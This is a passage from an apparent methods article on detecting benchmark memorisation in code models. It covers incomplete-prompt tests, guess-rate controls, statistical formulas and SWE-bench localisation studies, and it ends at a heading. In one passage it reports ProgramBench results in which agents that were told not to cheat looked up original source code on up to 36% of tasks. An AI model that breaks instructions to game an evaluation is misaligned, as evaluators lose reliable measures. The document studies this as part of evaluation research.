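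The removals were also too uneven for the overall pass rate of 45.1% to show what share of HumanEval GPT-4 had memorised. One incomplete prompt asks for a function called `strlen` that returns the length of a string, which any programmer could write. Another asks how many distinct characters a string contains, but leaves out that capitals do not matter. The original problem's answer for "xyzXYZ" is 3, but someone who had not seen it would probably say 6, so a pass would be good evidence of memory. A third, from MBPP, shortens "get the n smallest items from a dataset" to "get items from a dataset", which leaves almost no clue about which items to return.

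The drops also have mixed causes. Larbi and colleagues counted 3,114 errors that made programs crash, and 2,573 were of a type that Python reports when, for example, a function receives the wrong number or kind of inputs. That count includes some programs written from the original descriptions, but it suggests that many models failed because their functions took different inputs from those the tests supplied, though the models may have understood the task. The researchers add that new wording may stop a model from recognising a memorised problem. If so, part of the drop would have occurred even if the new prompts had been complete.

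### Removing one constraint from a longer problem

The longer contest problems in LiveCodeBench repeat more of their information, so several of the same researchers then asked whether short descriptions like HumanEval's had exaggerated the damage. They tested ten models on both benchmarks, with 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench. In one condition they removed a single constraint, in a second they made the wording and names vaguer, and in a third they added only typing and formatting errors. Each model wrote one program per prompt.

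| Change to the prompt | Average change on HumanEval (points) | Average change on LiveCodeBench (points) | LiveCodeBench: new passes / new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | -11.8 | -0.9 | 294 / 387 |
| Vaguer wording and names | -7.1 | -0.2 | 411 / 429 |
| Typing and formatting errors | about -1 | -0.4 | 296 / 338 |

The last column adds up the results of all ten models. A new pass is a problem that a model failed with the original prompt and solved with the changed one, and a new failure is the reverse. The figures for typing errors were calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals. On LiveCodeBench, the average changed little because hundreds of new passes and failures nearly cancelled each other out.

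The researchers summarise this as a ratio of new passes to new failures. When they removed a constraint, the average ratio was 0.20 on HumanEval and 0.89 on LiveCodeBench. The ratios they highlight in their introduction, 0.40 and 0.99, are for vaguer wording. Even 0.89 is a little high, because it is the average of the ten models' separate ratios, and one weak model with 24 new passes and 12 new failures raises it. If the counts for all ten models are pooled, the ratio is 0.76.

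The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. When a LiveCodeBench prompt loses a constraint, the examples and input format may still supply it, as they did for the smallest sum. The researchers also measured attention, or how heavily a model weighs each part of its prompt when producing the next word. On LiveCodeBench, 30 to 50% of attention went to the input/output format and the sample data. This fits their explanation, though a model can attend to a section without needing it.

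Another, simpler reason may be that many contest constraints don't affect what a correct Python program does. The researchers list 27 LiveCodeBench problems that at least two models solved only after a constraint was removed. In 20 of them, the missing constraint was a range of values or a limit on size. Without such a limit, someone who has never seen the problem can usually still write the same program. The HumanEval removals could change what the program had to do. One took out the instruction to insert a number between every two neighbouring items, and left only an instruction to insert it into the list.

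A model that remembers a problem could also solve it despite a missing constraint, and the study doesn't rule this out. The researchers call LiveCodeBench free of contamination because every problem has a publication date, but they don't compare those dates with the models' training cutoffs. The benchmark's problems go back to May 2023, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, the two strongest models in the study, came out in 2025. Jain and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had already found signs of contamination in its older problems.

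Still, memory is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between the benchmarks. Copies of HumanEval are widespread, so if memory were the main reason, models should have lost less performance there than on LiveCodeBench, but they lost much more. Comparing each model's losses on problems from before and after its training cutoff would help settle this. Redundant prompts should limit losses on both groups, while memory can limit them only on the older problems.

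The new passes have attracted the most attention because they suggest that less information can lead to better programs. In the problem about roads, a model first used a formula that works only for certain road networks. After the researchers deleted the limit on road lengths, the model used the correct formula. They argue that the limit had triggered a memorised shortcut, and that removing it forced the model to reason about the problem. They explain many of the other new passes in a similar way.

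These explanations need more evidence, because typing errors, which remove no information, produced about as many new passes as removing a constraint did. Small changes to a prompt evidently change some results for no particular reason. The researchers give more weight to problems that improved in at least two models, 27 with missing constraints and 69 with vaguer wording. But if each model's new passes had fallen on problems at random, about 31 and 58 problems would have improved in at least two models, so 27 is no more than chance would produce and 69 is only slightly more. Some of the explanations may be right, but running each prompt several times would be a better way to find out which.

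### Deleting a prompt step by step

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, went much further than removing one constraint. They took 50 LeetCode problems, removed the examples and constraints from all of them, and then changed what was left in up to ten steps. There were three kinds of change:

- **Deletion.** They deleted 10% of the remaining words and word fragments at each step, but kept the punctuation and code.
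- **Word swap.** Claude Sonnet 4 replaced one word at a time to change the task, for example "max" with "min".
- **Jargon.** Claude Sonnet 4 replaced one ordinary word at a time with an obscure technical term.

The researchers ran every condition once with the original function name and once with the neutral name `solved`. Of the six models, only GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the deletion test. The other three reason at length before answering, so to save money the researchers gave them only the word-swap and jargon prompts with neutral names. They graded all the programs with LeetCode's original tests.

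| Share that passed the original tests | Original name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | about 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Word swap | 46% | 34% |

In the word-swap condition, passing the old tests suggests that the model ignored the change and solved the original problem. With the original names, 54% of programs failed those tests, and the researchers count these as having adapted to the new task. Some of these programs may be wrong instead, but nobody wrote tests for the changed problems, so we can't tell which. The passes are also ambiguous, since a swapped word may not have changed the correct answer.

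The jargon results are weaker still. In the researchers' main example, the task is to count the unbroken runs of "non-space characters" in a string. When they replaced "characters" with "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and other terms, all six models still split the string at its spaces. The researchers see this as a failure to respond to the new wording, but a sensible programmer asked to count runs of non-space phonemes in a string would probably do the same. In the jargon condition, the reasoning models passed the original tests 4.0 percentage points more often than the others. In the word-swap condition, the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

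The deletion test is the most relevant to memory. According to the abstract, models still passed 85% of the time with 90% of the prompt deleted. They had failed about 8 to 15% of the problems before any changes, so the deletions barely lowered their pass rate when the original names were kept.

However, the paper is inconsistent about how much text was missing. If every step deletes 10% of what remains, ten steps leave about 35% of the prompt (0.9^10), and removing 90% would take 22 steps. The results section also describes a sharp fall in performance once at least 80% of the words had gone, which the stated method could not reach in ten steps. Perhaps each step really deleted 10% of the original length, or perhaps the 90% is a mistake. The difference matters because someone who has never seen a short problem can often reconstruct it from a third of its words, but seldom from a tenth.

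Replacing LeetCode's function names with the neutral `solved` makes the result more informative. The original names are usually descriptive, and together with a third of the problem text they may be enough for a model to solve a problem it has never seen. The median pass rate was still 65% with the neutral name, but the prompts kept the names and types of the function's inputs. For a problem like Two Sum, the model would still see that the function takes a list called `nums` and a number called `target` and returns a list, which is nearly enough to identify the task.

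Random deletion also gives the tester no control over which facts disappear. One prompt may lose mostly filler words, while another loses the word that defines the objective. Ismailov and Asanova did not sort the passes by what was missing or repeat the deletions on problems too new for the models to have seen, so the 65% could come mostly from memory or mostly from good guesses.

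## Running the test and estimating the guess rate

Ismailov and Asanova's 65% would be much easier to interpret alongside the pass rate of the same models on equally damaged prompts that they could not have seen in training. That pass rate would be an estimate of the guess rate. The comparison works only if the tester runs and scores both sets of prompts the same way.

### Cutting off other sources of information

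A model that can search the web may look up the missing information. Many code models now work as agents, which run commands on a computer, and telling them not to look things up isn't enough to stop them. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs, giving them each finished program and its documentation but not its source code. In one condition, four models had internet access but were told not to cheat. Nine AI judges inspected each run and found, by majority vote, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%, mostly by looking up the original source code. Removing those runs afterwards would have been unreliable, because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks for the three models that cheated most.

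The researchers therefore block the internet by default. They also copy the finished program into a clean environment, because the environment where they built it could contain files that reveal the source code. An incomplete-prompt test needs similar precautions. The model should have no web search, no memory of earlier conversations, and no access to folders that contain the full prompt, the hidden tests or other people's solutions.

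### One attempt or many

Suppose a model remembers nothing about a problem but has a 20% chance of guessing the missing detail on each attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − g)^n, where g is the guess rate. For ten attempts, that is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A tester who counts a problem as solved when any of ten programs passes could therefore report a success rate of 89% for a model with no memory of the problems. With a guess rate of only 5%, the chance of at least one success is still 40% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

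These figures apply when the model has the same chance of guessing correctly on every problem and each attempt is independent. A guess rate of 20% could also mean that the model always guesses correctly on one problem in five and never on the rest, in which case extra attempts would change nothing. Real models are somewhere in between. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had agents attempt each chain of 20 programming requests eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of chains on an average attempt. If the attempts had been independent and the chains equally difficult, it would have completed more than 99.9% of chains at least once in eight attempts, but it completed only 83.9%.

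The tester should fix the number of attempts before the test and use the same number for old and fresh problems, because nobody knows in advance how much extra attempts will help. A single program at temperature 0, as in the HackerRank study, shows only the model's default answer, while ten programs at a higher temperature show how consistently the model produces it, as long as the tester reports the average pass rate and not the share of problems with at least one pass. An unusual detail that appears in all ten programs is much less likely to be due to chance than one that appears in two.

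### Sorting the outputs

Five categories describe the outputs better than pass or fail alone. The table applies them to a version of The Last Big Night, the invented problem about ships, that omits the order of the counts and both examples.

| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Expected program | Reads the counts from the latest night and passes the hidden tests |
| Other reasonable reading | Reads the counts from the earliest night and is otherwise correct |
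| Question to the user | Asks which night comes first |
| Refusal | Declines to write a program because the prompt is incomplete |
| Error | Writes a program that crashes or is wrong under either reading |

The tester has already written the program that a stranger would write, and this program helps separate other reasonable readings of the prompt from errors. If the model's program gives the same outputs as this one on a varied set of inputs, the model has read the prompt as a stranger would. When the prompt allows several readings, the tester needs a program for each, and a person should check any model program that matches none of them.

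Only the expected program counts as a success in the calculations below. The tester should still count questions separately, because asking about the order doesn't show whether the model remembers it. Telling the model to write a program without asking anything will reduce the number of questions, but the tester must then give the same instruction with the fresh problems. Some models ask a question and write a program in the same reply, so the tester should decide beforehand how to count such replies.

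The model's comments and explanations are also worth keeping. A comment that the counts start with the latest night would be evidence of memory, because the prompt doesn't contain that fact, even if the program crashes for some other reason. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a count of such statements in ordinary attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, where nobody asked the models to list their instructions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden test rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi-K3 in 1 of 63.

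### From a pass rate to a share of recalled problems

A simple model connects the pass rate to memory. Let r be the share of problems for which the code model recalls the missing information, and suppose that it passes all of these. It has to guess on the remaining share, 1 − r, and guesses correctly at the rate g. The pass rate on incomplete prompts, s, is then

s = r + (1 − r)g

and solving for r gives

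r = (s − g) / (1 − g).

The table applies the formula to the original Codex on HackerRank problems. Nobody measured g in that study, so the guess rates are assumptions.

| Information removed | Passed | s | Assumed g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input/output specification | 84 of 100 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Input/output specification | 84 of 100 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Input/output specification | 84 of 100 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
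| Everything after the first sentence | 33 of 88 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Everything after the first sentence | 33 of 88 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Unless the guess rate g is measured, a model that passes 84 problems out of 100 could have recalled most of them or none. A guess rate of 0.5 is more believable than 0.84 because some of the input formats are conventional and others are odd. A low rate is easier to defend for the first sentences, and if g is 0.05, the estimated recall rate is almost the same as the raw pass rate.

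The number of problems adds more uncertainty. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying pass rates that fit an observed count, and it still works when the count is close to zero or to the maximum. For an observed share p of n problems, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval is 76 to 90% for 84 of 100 and 28 to 48% for 33 of 88. If g were exactly 0.05, the second interval would put r between 0.24 and 0.45.

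The estimate of g is also uncertain. If a model passes 10 of 20 fresh problems, the Wilson interval for g runs from 30% to 70%. An s of 0.84 could then mean an r anywhere from 0.47 to 0.77, even before counting the uncertainty in s. If the model passes none of the 20, the guess rate could still be as high as 16%. Testing 200 old problems but only 20 fresh ones is therefore a poor use of effort.

The formula also depends on some assumptions that are easy to overlook:

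- **The model can write the program once it has the information.** If it recalls what a problem asks but can't solve it, the problem counts as a failure and r comes out too low.
- **Recall always leads to the expected program.** A model that remembers the input order but asks about it anyway also lowers r.
- **Recall and guessing are unrelated.** Widely copied problems may also be the most conventional ones. Suppose a model recalls half of the problems, and that these include all the guessable ones, which make up 30% of the total. It passes 50%, but the formula gives an r of only 0.29.
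- **The guess rate is right for these particular problems.** If the fresh problems are harder to guess than the old ones, g comes out too low and r too high. A negative r usually means the reverse, or bad luck with a small sample.

### Working out the odds from the missing details

A tester can sometimes estimate the guess rate for one problem by counting the alternatives. Suppose a prompt leaves out which of four orders the input comes in, which of three rounding rules applies, and a bonus that could be any digit from 0 to 9. If the values for each detail are equally likely and the details are independent, the chance of guessing all three correctly is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/10, or 1 in 120.

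Real alternatives are seldom equally likely. If the problem uses an order that 70% of programmers would choose and a rounding rule that 60% would choose, the chance rises to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1, about 1 in 24. The details may also be connected. The four vocal ranges in the Bach task, for example, would not take four separate guesses.

A match with odds of 1 in 120 is also weaker evidence when it comes from a large set of problems. Across 100 such problems, the chance of at least one lucky match is 57%. A report of a single match should therefore include the total number of problems tested, counting those on which the model produced nothing unusual.

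### Fresh problems as a control

Measuring the guess rate is usually better than calculating it. The tester takes problems published after the model's training data were collected, removes the same kind of information from them, and runs the model on them with the same settings. The pass rate on these problems estimates g.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test can be without this step. Earlier researchers had searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a particular quotation, and took success as a sign that the model had memorised it. The method worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated that success, then got the same result with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Llama 2 was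 trained. Success with this method was therefore not evidence that Llama 2 had memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have done so.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, provide a good model for a control, although they tested mathematics rather than code. They cut problems off partway through, let language models continue the text, and checked whether the continuation matched the missing words exactly and whether it contained the right answer. One problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, asks, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2^24 a perfect nth power?" Given only the text up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, invented a different question about divisors.

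For the main comparison, the researchers showed the models the first 60% of each problem and used LiveMathBench, a newer set of 100 problems, as the control.

| | MATH-500: completed exactly | MATH-500: answered correctly | LiveMathBench: completed exactly | LiveMathBench: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

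This design has two controls. It compares one model on old and new problems, and two models on the same problems. The exact completions are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500. Even if Llama's 3.8% is entirely guesswork and Qwen would guess equally well, the formula gives an r of 0.53.

The correct answers are much weaker evidence than the exact completions. Given the full problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 correctly but only 7.0% of LiveMathBench. The newer problems were far too difficult for it, so it could hardly have answered many of them from incomplete text, whatever the guess rate. Llama3.1-8B is a poor control for a similar reason, since it answered just 1.6% of MATH-500 even with the full text. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, is a better control. It answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% when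 given only the first 60% of each, so it either guessed a fair number of the endings or had memorised some of them too. Problem difficulty matters much less for the exact completions, because a model can write out a question that it can't solve.

Wu and colleagues also report results for the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. These two editions are much better matched, with 30 problems each in the same style.

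| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly from the full problem | 4 | 5 |
| Answered correctly from the first 60% | 4 | 0 |
| Completed exactly from the first 60% | 6 | 0 |

With the full text, the model did about equally well on both editions, but after the text was cut, it could still solve problems only from 2024. When the researchers averaged 16 answers per problem, the full-text scores were further apart, at 18.3% for 2024 and 6.9% for 2025. Even so, cutting the text reduced the 2024 score only to 14.6%, but reduced the 2025 score to 0.8%. The numbers are small, but this comparison of answers is more convincing than the one with LiveMathBench.

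The settings also had a large effect on the score. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem as plain text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly when it always chose the likeliest next word, and 45.5% when the researchers averaged its score over 16 more varied answers. With the same text in the model's official chat format, which marks it as a message from a user, the score was 20.2%. A tester who ran the old problems as plain text and the fresh ones as chat messages could mistake the effect of the format for memorisation.

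### How much is missing

The guess rate also depends on how much of the problem the tester removes. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often tests like Wu and colleagues' give false alarms, using seven small open-weight models and the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. Given the first 40% or 60% of a problem, no model ever completed the text exactly. Given the first 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time, partly because AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is missing. The rate was still 6.2% for AIME 2026 alone, which is more recent than all seven models.

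The same pattern appeared on MATH-500 with a 60% cut and a looser measure that accepts close matches. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced a close match for 31.5% of the problems that had at most eight words missing, but for only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. So in a code test, the fresh problems used as a control have to match the old ones in how much information is missing and what kind. Deleting the objective from old problems and the size limits from fresh ones would produce pass rates that are hardly comparable.

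Anand combines the results of all seven models, which gives 420 attempts at each cut, and estimates that the rate of exact completions at the 40% and 60% cuts is at most 0.9%. This limit is probably too low, because the 420 attempts cover the same 60 problems seven times. For any one model, zero exact completions in 60 attempts is consistent with a rate of up to 6%.

### When old and fresh problems differ

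Researchers used full prompts to compare models' performance on old and new programming problems before anyone used new problems as a control in an incomplete-prompt test. In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. Arefin and colleagues found a similar drop on LeetCode. Such a drop could also occur because the newer problems are harder or in a different style.

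Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, followed up He's result using many years of problems from Codeforces and Project Euler. They found no statistically significant change in the mix of difficulty ratings or topics after GPT-4's training cutoff in September 2021. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub and compared problems of similar difficulty. GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions before the cutoff, but this link disappeared after it. Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds of a correct answer on Project Euler.

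This is better evidence than a simple drop, because a general rise in difficulty would not explain why popularity stopped predicting success. The evidence is stronger for Codeforces than for Project Euler, where the models solved none of the 73 later problems, so there were no successes to predict. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could affect both a model's exposure to a problem and its performance on it. The same count would be useful in an incomplete-prompt test. If success depends on recall, removing information should reduce success less on widely copied problems than on obscure ones of equal difficulty.

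Testers can also allow for differences in difficulty by running all the problems twice, with full and incomplete prompts. Suppose a model passes 80% of old problems with full prompts and 40% with incomplete ones, while its rates for fresh problems are 20% and 10%. Using the unadjusted rates of 0.4 and 0.1 in the formula gives an r of 0.33. But removing the information halved the pass rate in both groups, so the results show no sign that the model found the missing information more often in the old problems. Dividing each incomplete-prompt rate by its full-prompt rate gives 0.5 for both s and g, and r falls to 0. This correction is rough, because memory may also have raised the 80% pass rate.

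A publication date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new to the model. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition. Cooper and colleagues had the same difficulty with books. Their control for *The Hunger Games* was a recent prequel that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they had to remove the quotations. A partly familiar control raises g and lowers r, which at least biases the test against finding memorisation.

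The cutoff also has to be right for each model. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) split 1,000 data-science tasks at June 2024 and found that pass rates were an average of 3.5% lower on the later ones. But it used the same date for all 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data probably go well beyond it. Only 96 tasks came after the cutoff, so with a pass rate near 60%, chance alone could move a result by about ten percentage points in either direction. The paper describes the comparison as a sensitivity check and not conclusive evidence against memorisation.

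### People and other models as controls

The tester can also estimate g by using programmers who have never seen the problem. The tester gives them the incomplete prompt and asks them to write the most likely program or, more quickly, just fill in the missing details. They should get as many attempts as the model. People are especially useful when there are few fresh problems of the right kind. A model's training data may include thousands of problems from the same site, so the model can probably predict the site's conventions better than most people can. A guess rate from programmers who don't know the site would be too low, which would make r too high. Regular users of the site who haven't seen the particular problem are a better choice.

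Other models can replace the human guessers. Anand counted a close match as specific to one model only when models from other families usually failed to produce anything similar for the same problem. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on MATH-500 from 22.6% to 11.4%, and no model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family had a rate above 1.6%. The method discounts endings that any capable model could predict, but it can also discount memorised ones, because a famous problem may be in every company's training data.

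Using a model with known training data avoids some of this uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose developers have published its training data. They gave it the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from those data and 5,000 from later entries. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, compared with an estimated 1.84% for unseen passages, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent recall. With 50 missing tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Cooper and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, which gives 5.7% for ten tokens. The formula above gives 5.8%, because it also counts recalled passages that the model would have guessed anyway. The two methods differ much more when g is large.

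Meeus and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3-32B from before and after it trained on one set of Python functions. The later version completed 1.6% of the functions nearly word for word, but the earlier version had already completed 1.2%. The earlier version may have seen near-copies elsewhere, or the functions may have been conventional enough to predict. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) used a control model with separate training data and examined only fairly long pieces of missing code, because memory and general ability are hard to tell apart in short ones.

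One can also look for predictable text without a second model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compares how likely a continuation is after its own beginning with how likely it is in general. A stock phrase is likely almost everywhere, so the ratio of the two stays low and the phrase doesn't count as memorised. But Anand found that phrases and style shared across problems explained only 21% of the close matches on MATH-500. More often, the beginning of a problem determined its ending, for example when the last words restated a quantity that the text had already defined. Such an ending is unlikely in general but very likely after its own beginning, so the ratio would be high even for a model that had never seen the problem. This error would show up on fresh problems with equally predictable endings.

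## Removing the codebase from software-repair tasks

The experiments described so far mostly cut sentences from short problems. A software-repair task contains far more to cut, because most of what a programmer needs is in the existing code. Researchers have removed all of that code and asked models to locate the bug from little more than a description of it.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

Most of these tests use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to public software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,294. Each had to resolve an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and change the project's tests. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it.

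Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. It has the four parts of every SWE-bench task:

- **Issue:** A user reports that Django's built-in checks reject a certain sort order with the error `models.E015`, although sorting that way works.
- **Repository:** This is all of Django's code as it stood before the repair.
- **Gold patch:** The developers' own repair changes the file `django/db/models/base.py` so that the check accepts the sort order.
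- **Hidden tests:** Some check that the repair works, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

A model normally gets the issue and the repository and has to write a patch that passes the tests. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has about 3,000 non-test files. The gold patch changes only 1.7 of those files on average.

Some issues were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI therefore had 93 professional developers review the tasks, and in 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that passed the review (*UTBoost*, 2025). Epoch AI, a research group, says Verified mainly tests the ability to fix simple bugs in a few well-known repositories.

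The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By October 2025, the top entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had solved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%). OpenAI has since stopped reporting Verified scores because of contamination, and Anthropic leaves out tasks that show signs of memorisation, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination at the start by comparing tasks from before and after 2023. They found little difference for most models, which they took as a good sign. But Claude 2 solved only 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, even when given the right files. With scores that low, any effect of memorisation would have been hard to detect.

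### Naming the faulty file

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched any file in the gold patch. The repositories in SWE-Bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be correct.

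Without seeing any code, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified issues. It did nearly as well as a tool built by Tamoyan and colleagues that lets a model search the repository before it answers. With its best model, the tool's first guess recovered 81% of the gold patch's files, on a slightly stricter measure. o3's result matters for full repairs too, because Tamoyan and colleagues found that agents spend about half their turns locating the fault.

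Some issues reveal the answer. Liang and colleagues found a correct path or a matching import statement in 27% of the Verified issues, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several that give the whole gold patch. Liang and colleagues therefore scored the models again without the issues that mention paths. The averages below cover all ten models.

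| Issues | o3, all issues | o3, no path given | Average, all issues | Average, no path given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample of 200) | 69% | 63% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 59% | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular Python repositories | 55% | 47% | 50% | 37% |
| RefactorBench | 43% | 42% | 34% | 33% |
| C# repositories | 30% | 18% | 25% | 12% |

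The last two rows provide little evidence about memorisation, because the C# tasks use a different programming language and the RefactorBench tasks involve reorganising code. RefactorBench instructions also average only 15 tokens, compared with 451 for a Verified issue.

Issues from other popular Python repositories make a better comparison, but the files they concern may simply be harder to find. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could search the code. In earlier work, the best of these agents, using a Claude 3.5 model, listed all the right files in their first five guesses for over 80% of issues in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. On issues from 46 popular Python projects, they did so for at most 35%. Memory may also account for some of that gap, since an agent can remember a repository that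 it is searching. But the newer set has a wider range of issues, including feature requests and questions about how to use the software.

The top two rows are close together. Liang and colleagues take the higher scores on Verified as a sign that models had extra exposure to those 500 tasks. Without the issues that mention paths, however, the average difference is less than two percentage points, and two of the ten models did better on the rest of SWE-bench. Verified's developers also chose its tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which would make the right file easier to guess.

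### Knowing a library and remembering an issue

Liang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorisation. A model may remember a particular issue and its repair, or it may know the SWE-bench repositories unusually well. The second is close to what people usually call expertise.

In one of their examples, the answer is `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, a file in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Programmers import the library's ridge regression method with `from sklearn.linear_model import Ridge`, so anyone who has used it could guess most of that path without having read any bug report. Developers depend on such knowledge, and *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) tries to give it to agents by letting them search a project's past changes.

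The Django example is harder. The error code and the wording of the issue point to the code for database models, but a regular Django user might equally choose `django/core/checks/model_checks.py`, a real file containing other model checks. A correct answer is therefore better evidence of memory here than in the scikit-learn case, though far from proof.

Renamed files could help to separate the two kinds of memory. For example, scikit-learn later renamed `ridge.py` to `_ridge.py`. If an issue doesn't mention a version, a model that knows only the current layout should give the new name, so a model that gives the old name has probably seen the older code or the issue itself.

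Comparing the sets of issues is another way to separate knowledge of the repositories from memory of particular issues. In the table, scores on newer issues from the same repositories are far below those on older ones and almost the same as those on issues from other repositories. This suggests that the models remembered the older issues or their repairs. If their advantage came from knowing the repositories, they should do about as well on the newer issues as on the older ones, and much better than on issues from elsewhere.

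The first version of the paper, from June 2025, suggested the opposite. On 344 newer issues from Django, scikit-learn and the mathematics library SymPy, the ten models named a correct file 59% of the time on average. That was only about five points below their score on the rest of SWE-bench, and 13 points above their 46% on the other repositories, pandas and PyTorch. The later version uses different samples for both sets, and the same models score 50% on each. Two reasonable samples of newer issues therefore lead to quite different estimates of how much knowing a repository helps.

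### The comparison that holds up best

The most useful comparison is between the rest of SWE-bench and the newer issues, excluding issues that mention a path. Both sets use the same repositories and programming language, and neither has the advantage that Verified gets from its clear descriptions. The average fell from 57% to 39% on the newer issues. All ten models did worse on them, by 13 to 24 points. With about 160 issues in each set, even a 13-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

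If the newer issues serve as the fresh problems, the formula from the previous section gives

r = (0.57 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.3.

Memory would then have helped the models on about three in ten of the older issues. The estimate from the June sample is only about one in ten, although it includes issues that mention paths.

Both figures could be too low, because the models' training data may also include some of the newer repairs. Most of the newer issues date from after SWE-bench was assembled in 2023, but Claude 4's training data run to March 2025.

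They could also be too high. Projects add and move files, so a model that knows a repository's layout from 2023 may name the wrong file for a later bug, even if it remembered none of the issues. Giving the model a current list of files with both old and newer issues would remove this problem, but Liang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Rewriting a missing function

In Liang and colleagues' second task, the model had to rewrite the functions that the gold patch had changed. They deleted these functions from the file and gave the model the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then split the model's code into overlapping sequences of five tokens and calculated what percentage of them also appeared in the developers' repaired version. If the model repeated a sequence, the repeats counted only up to the number of times the sequence occurred in that version.

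Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, at 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Its overlap was 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other repositories. The pattern was much weaker in some other models. GPT-4.1 went from 8.3% on Verified to 6.1% on newer issues, and its highest overlap, 11.5%, was on the C# tasks.

Liang and colleagues argue that such overlap must come from memory, because the models were given only the issue and the function names. But their prompt also includes the rest of the file, which shows how the project names its variables and how neighbouring functions work. Some five-token sequences, such as `for i in range(`, are also common across Python programs. The drop from 34.9% to 18.2% is therefore more informative than the 34.9% itself, though the drop could partly reflect easier functions in Verified.

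They also compared the models' code with the original, faulty functions. On Verified and the rest of SWE-bench, the Claude models' code was closer to the repaired version, by up to about six percentage points. On the newer issues, six of the eight models that did this task wrote code closer to the faulty version. One would expect this if the training data included the faulty functions but not their repairs. One would also expect it if the newer bugs were harder to fix, because a model that can solve an issue will write something like the repair even if the repair wasn't in its training data. Checking only the functions that passed the tests would help to separate these explanations.

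### Continuing from the code above

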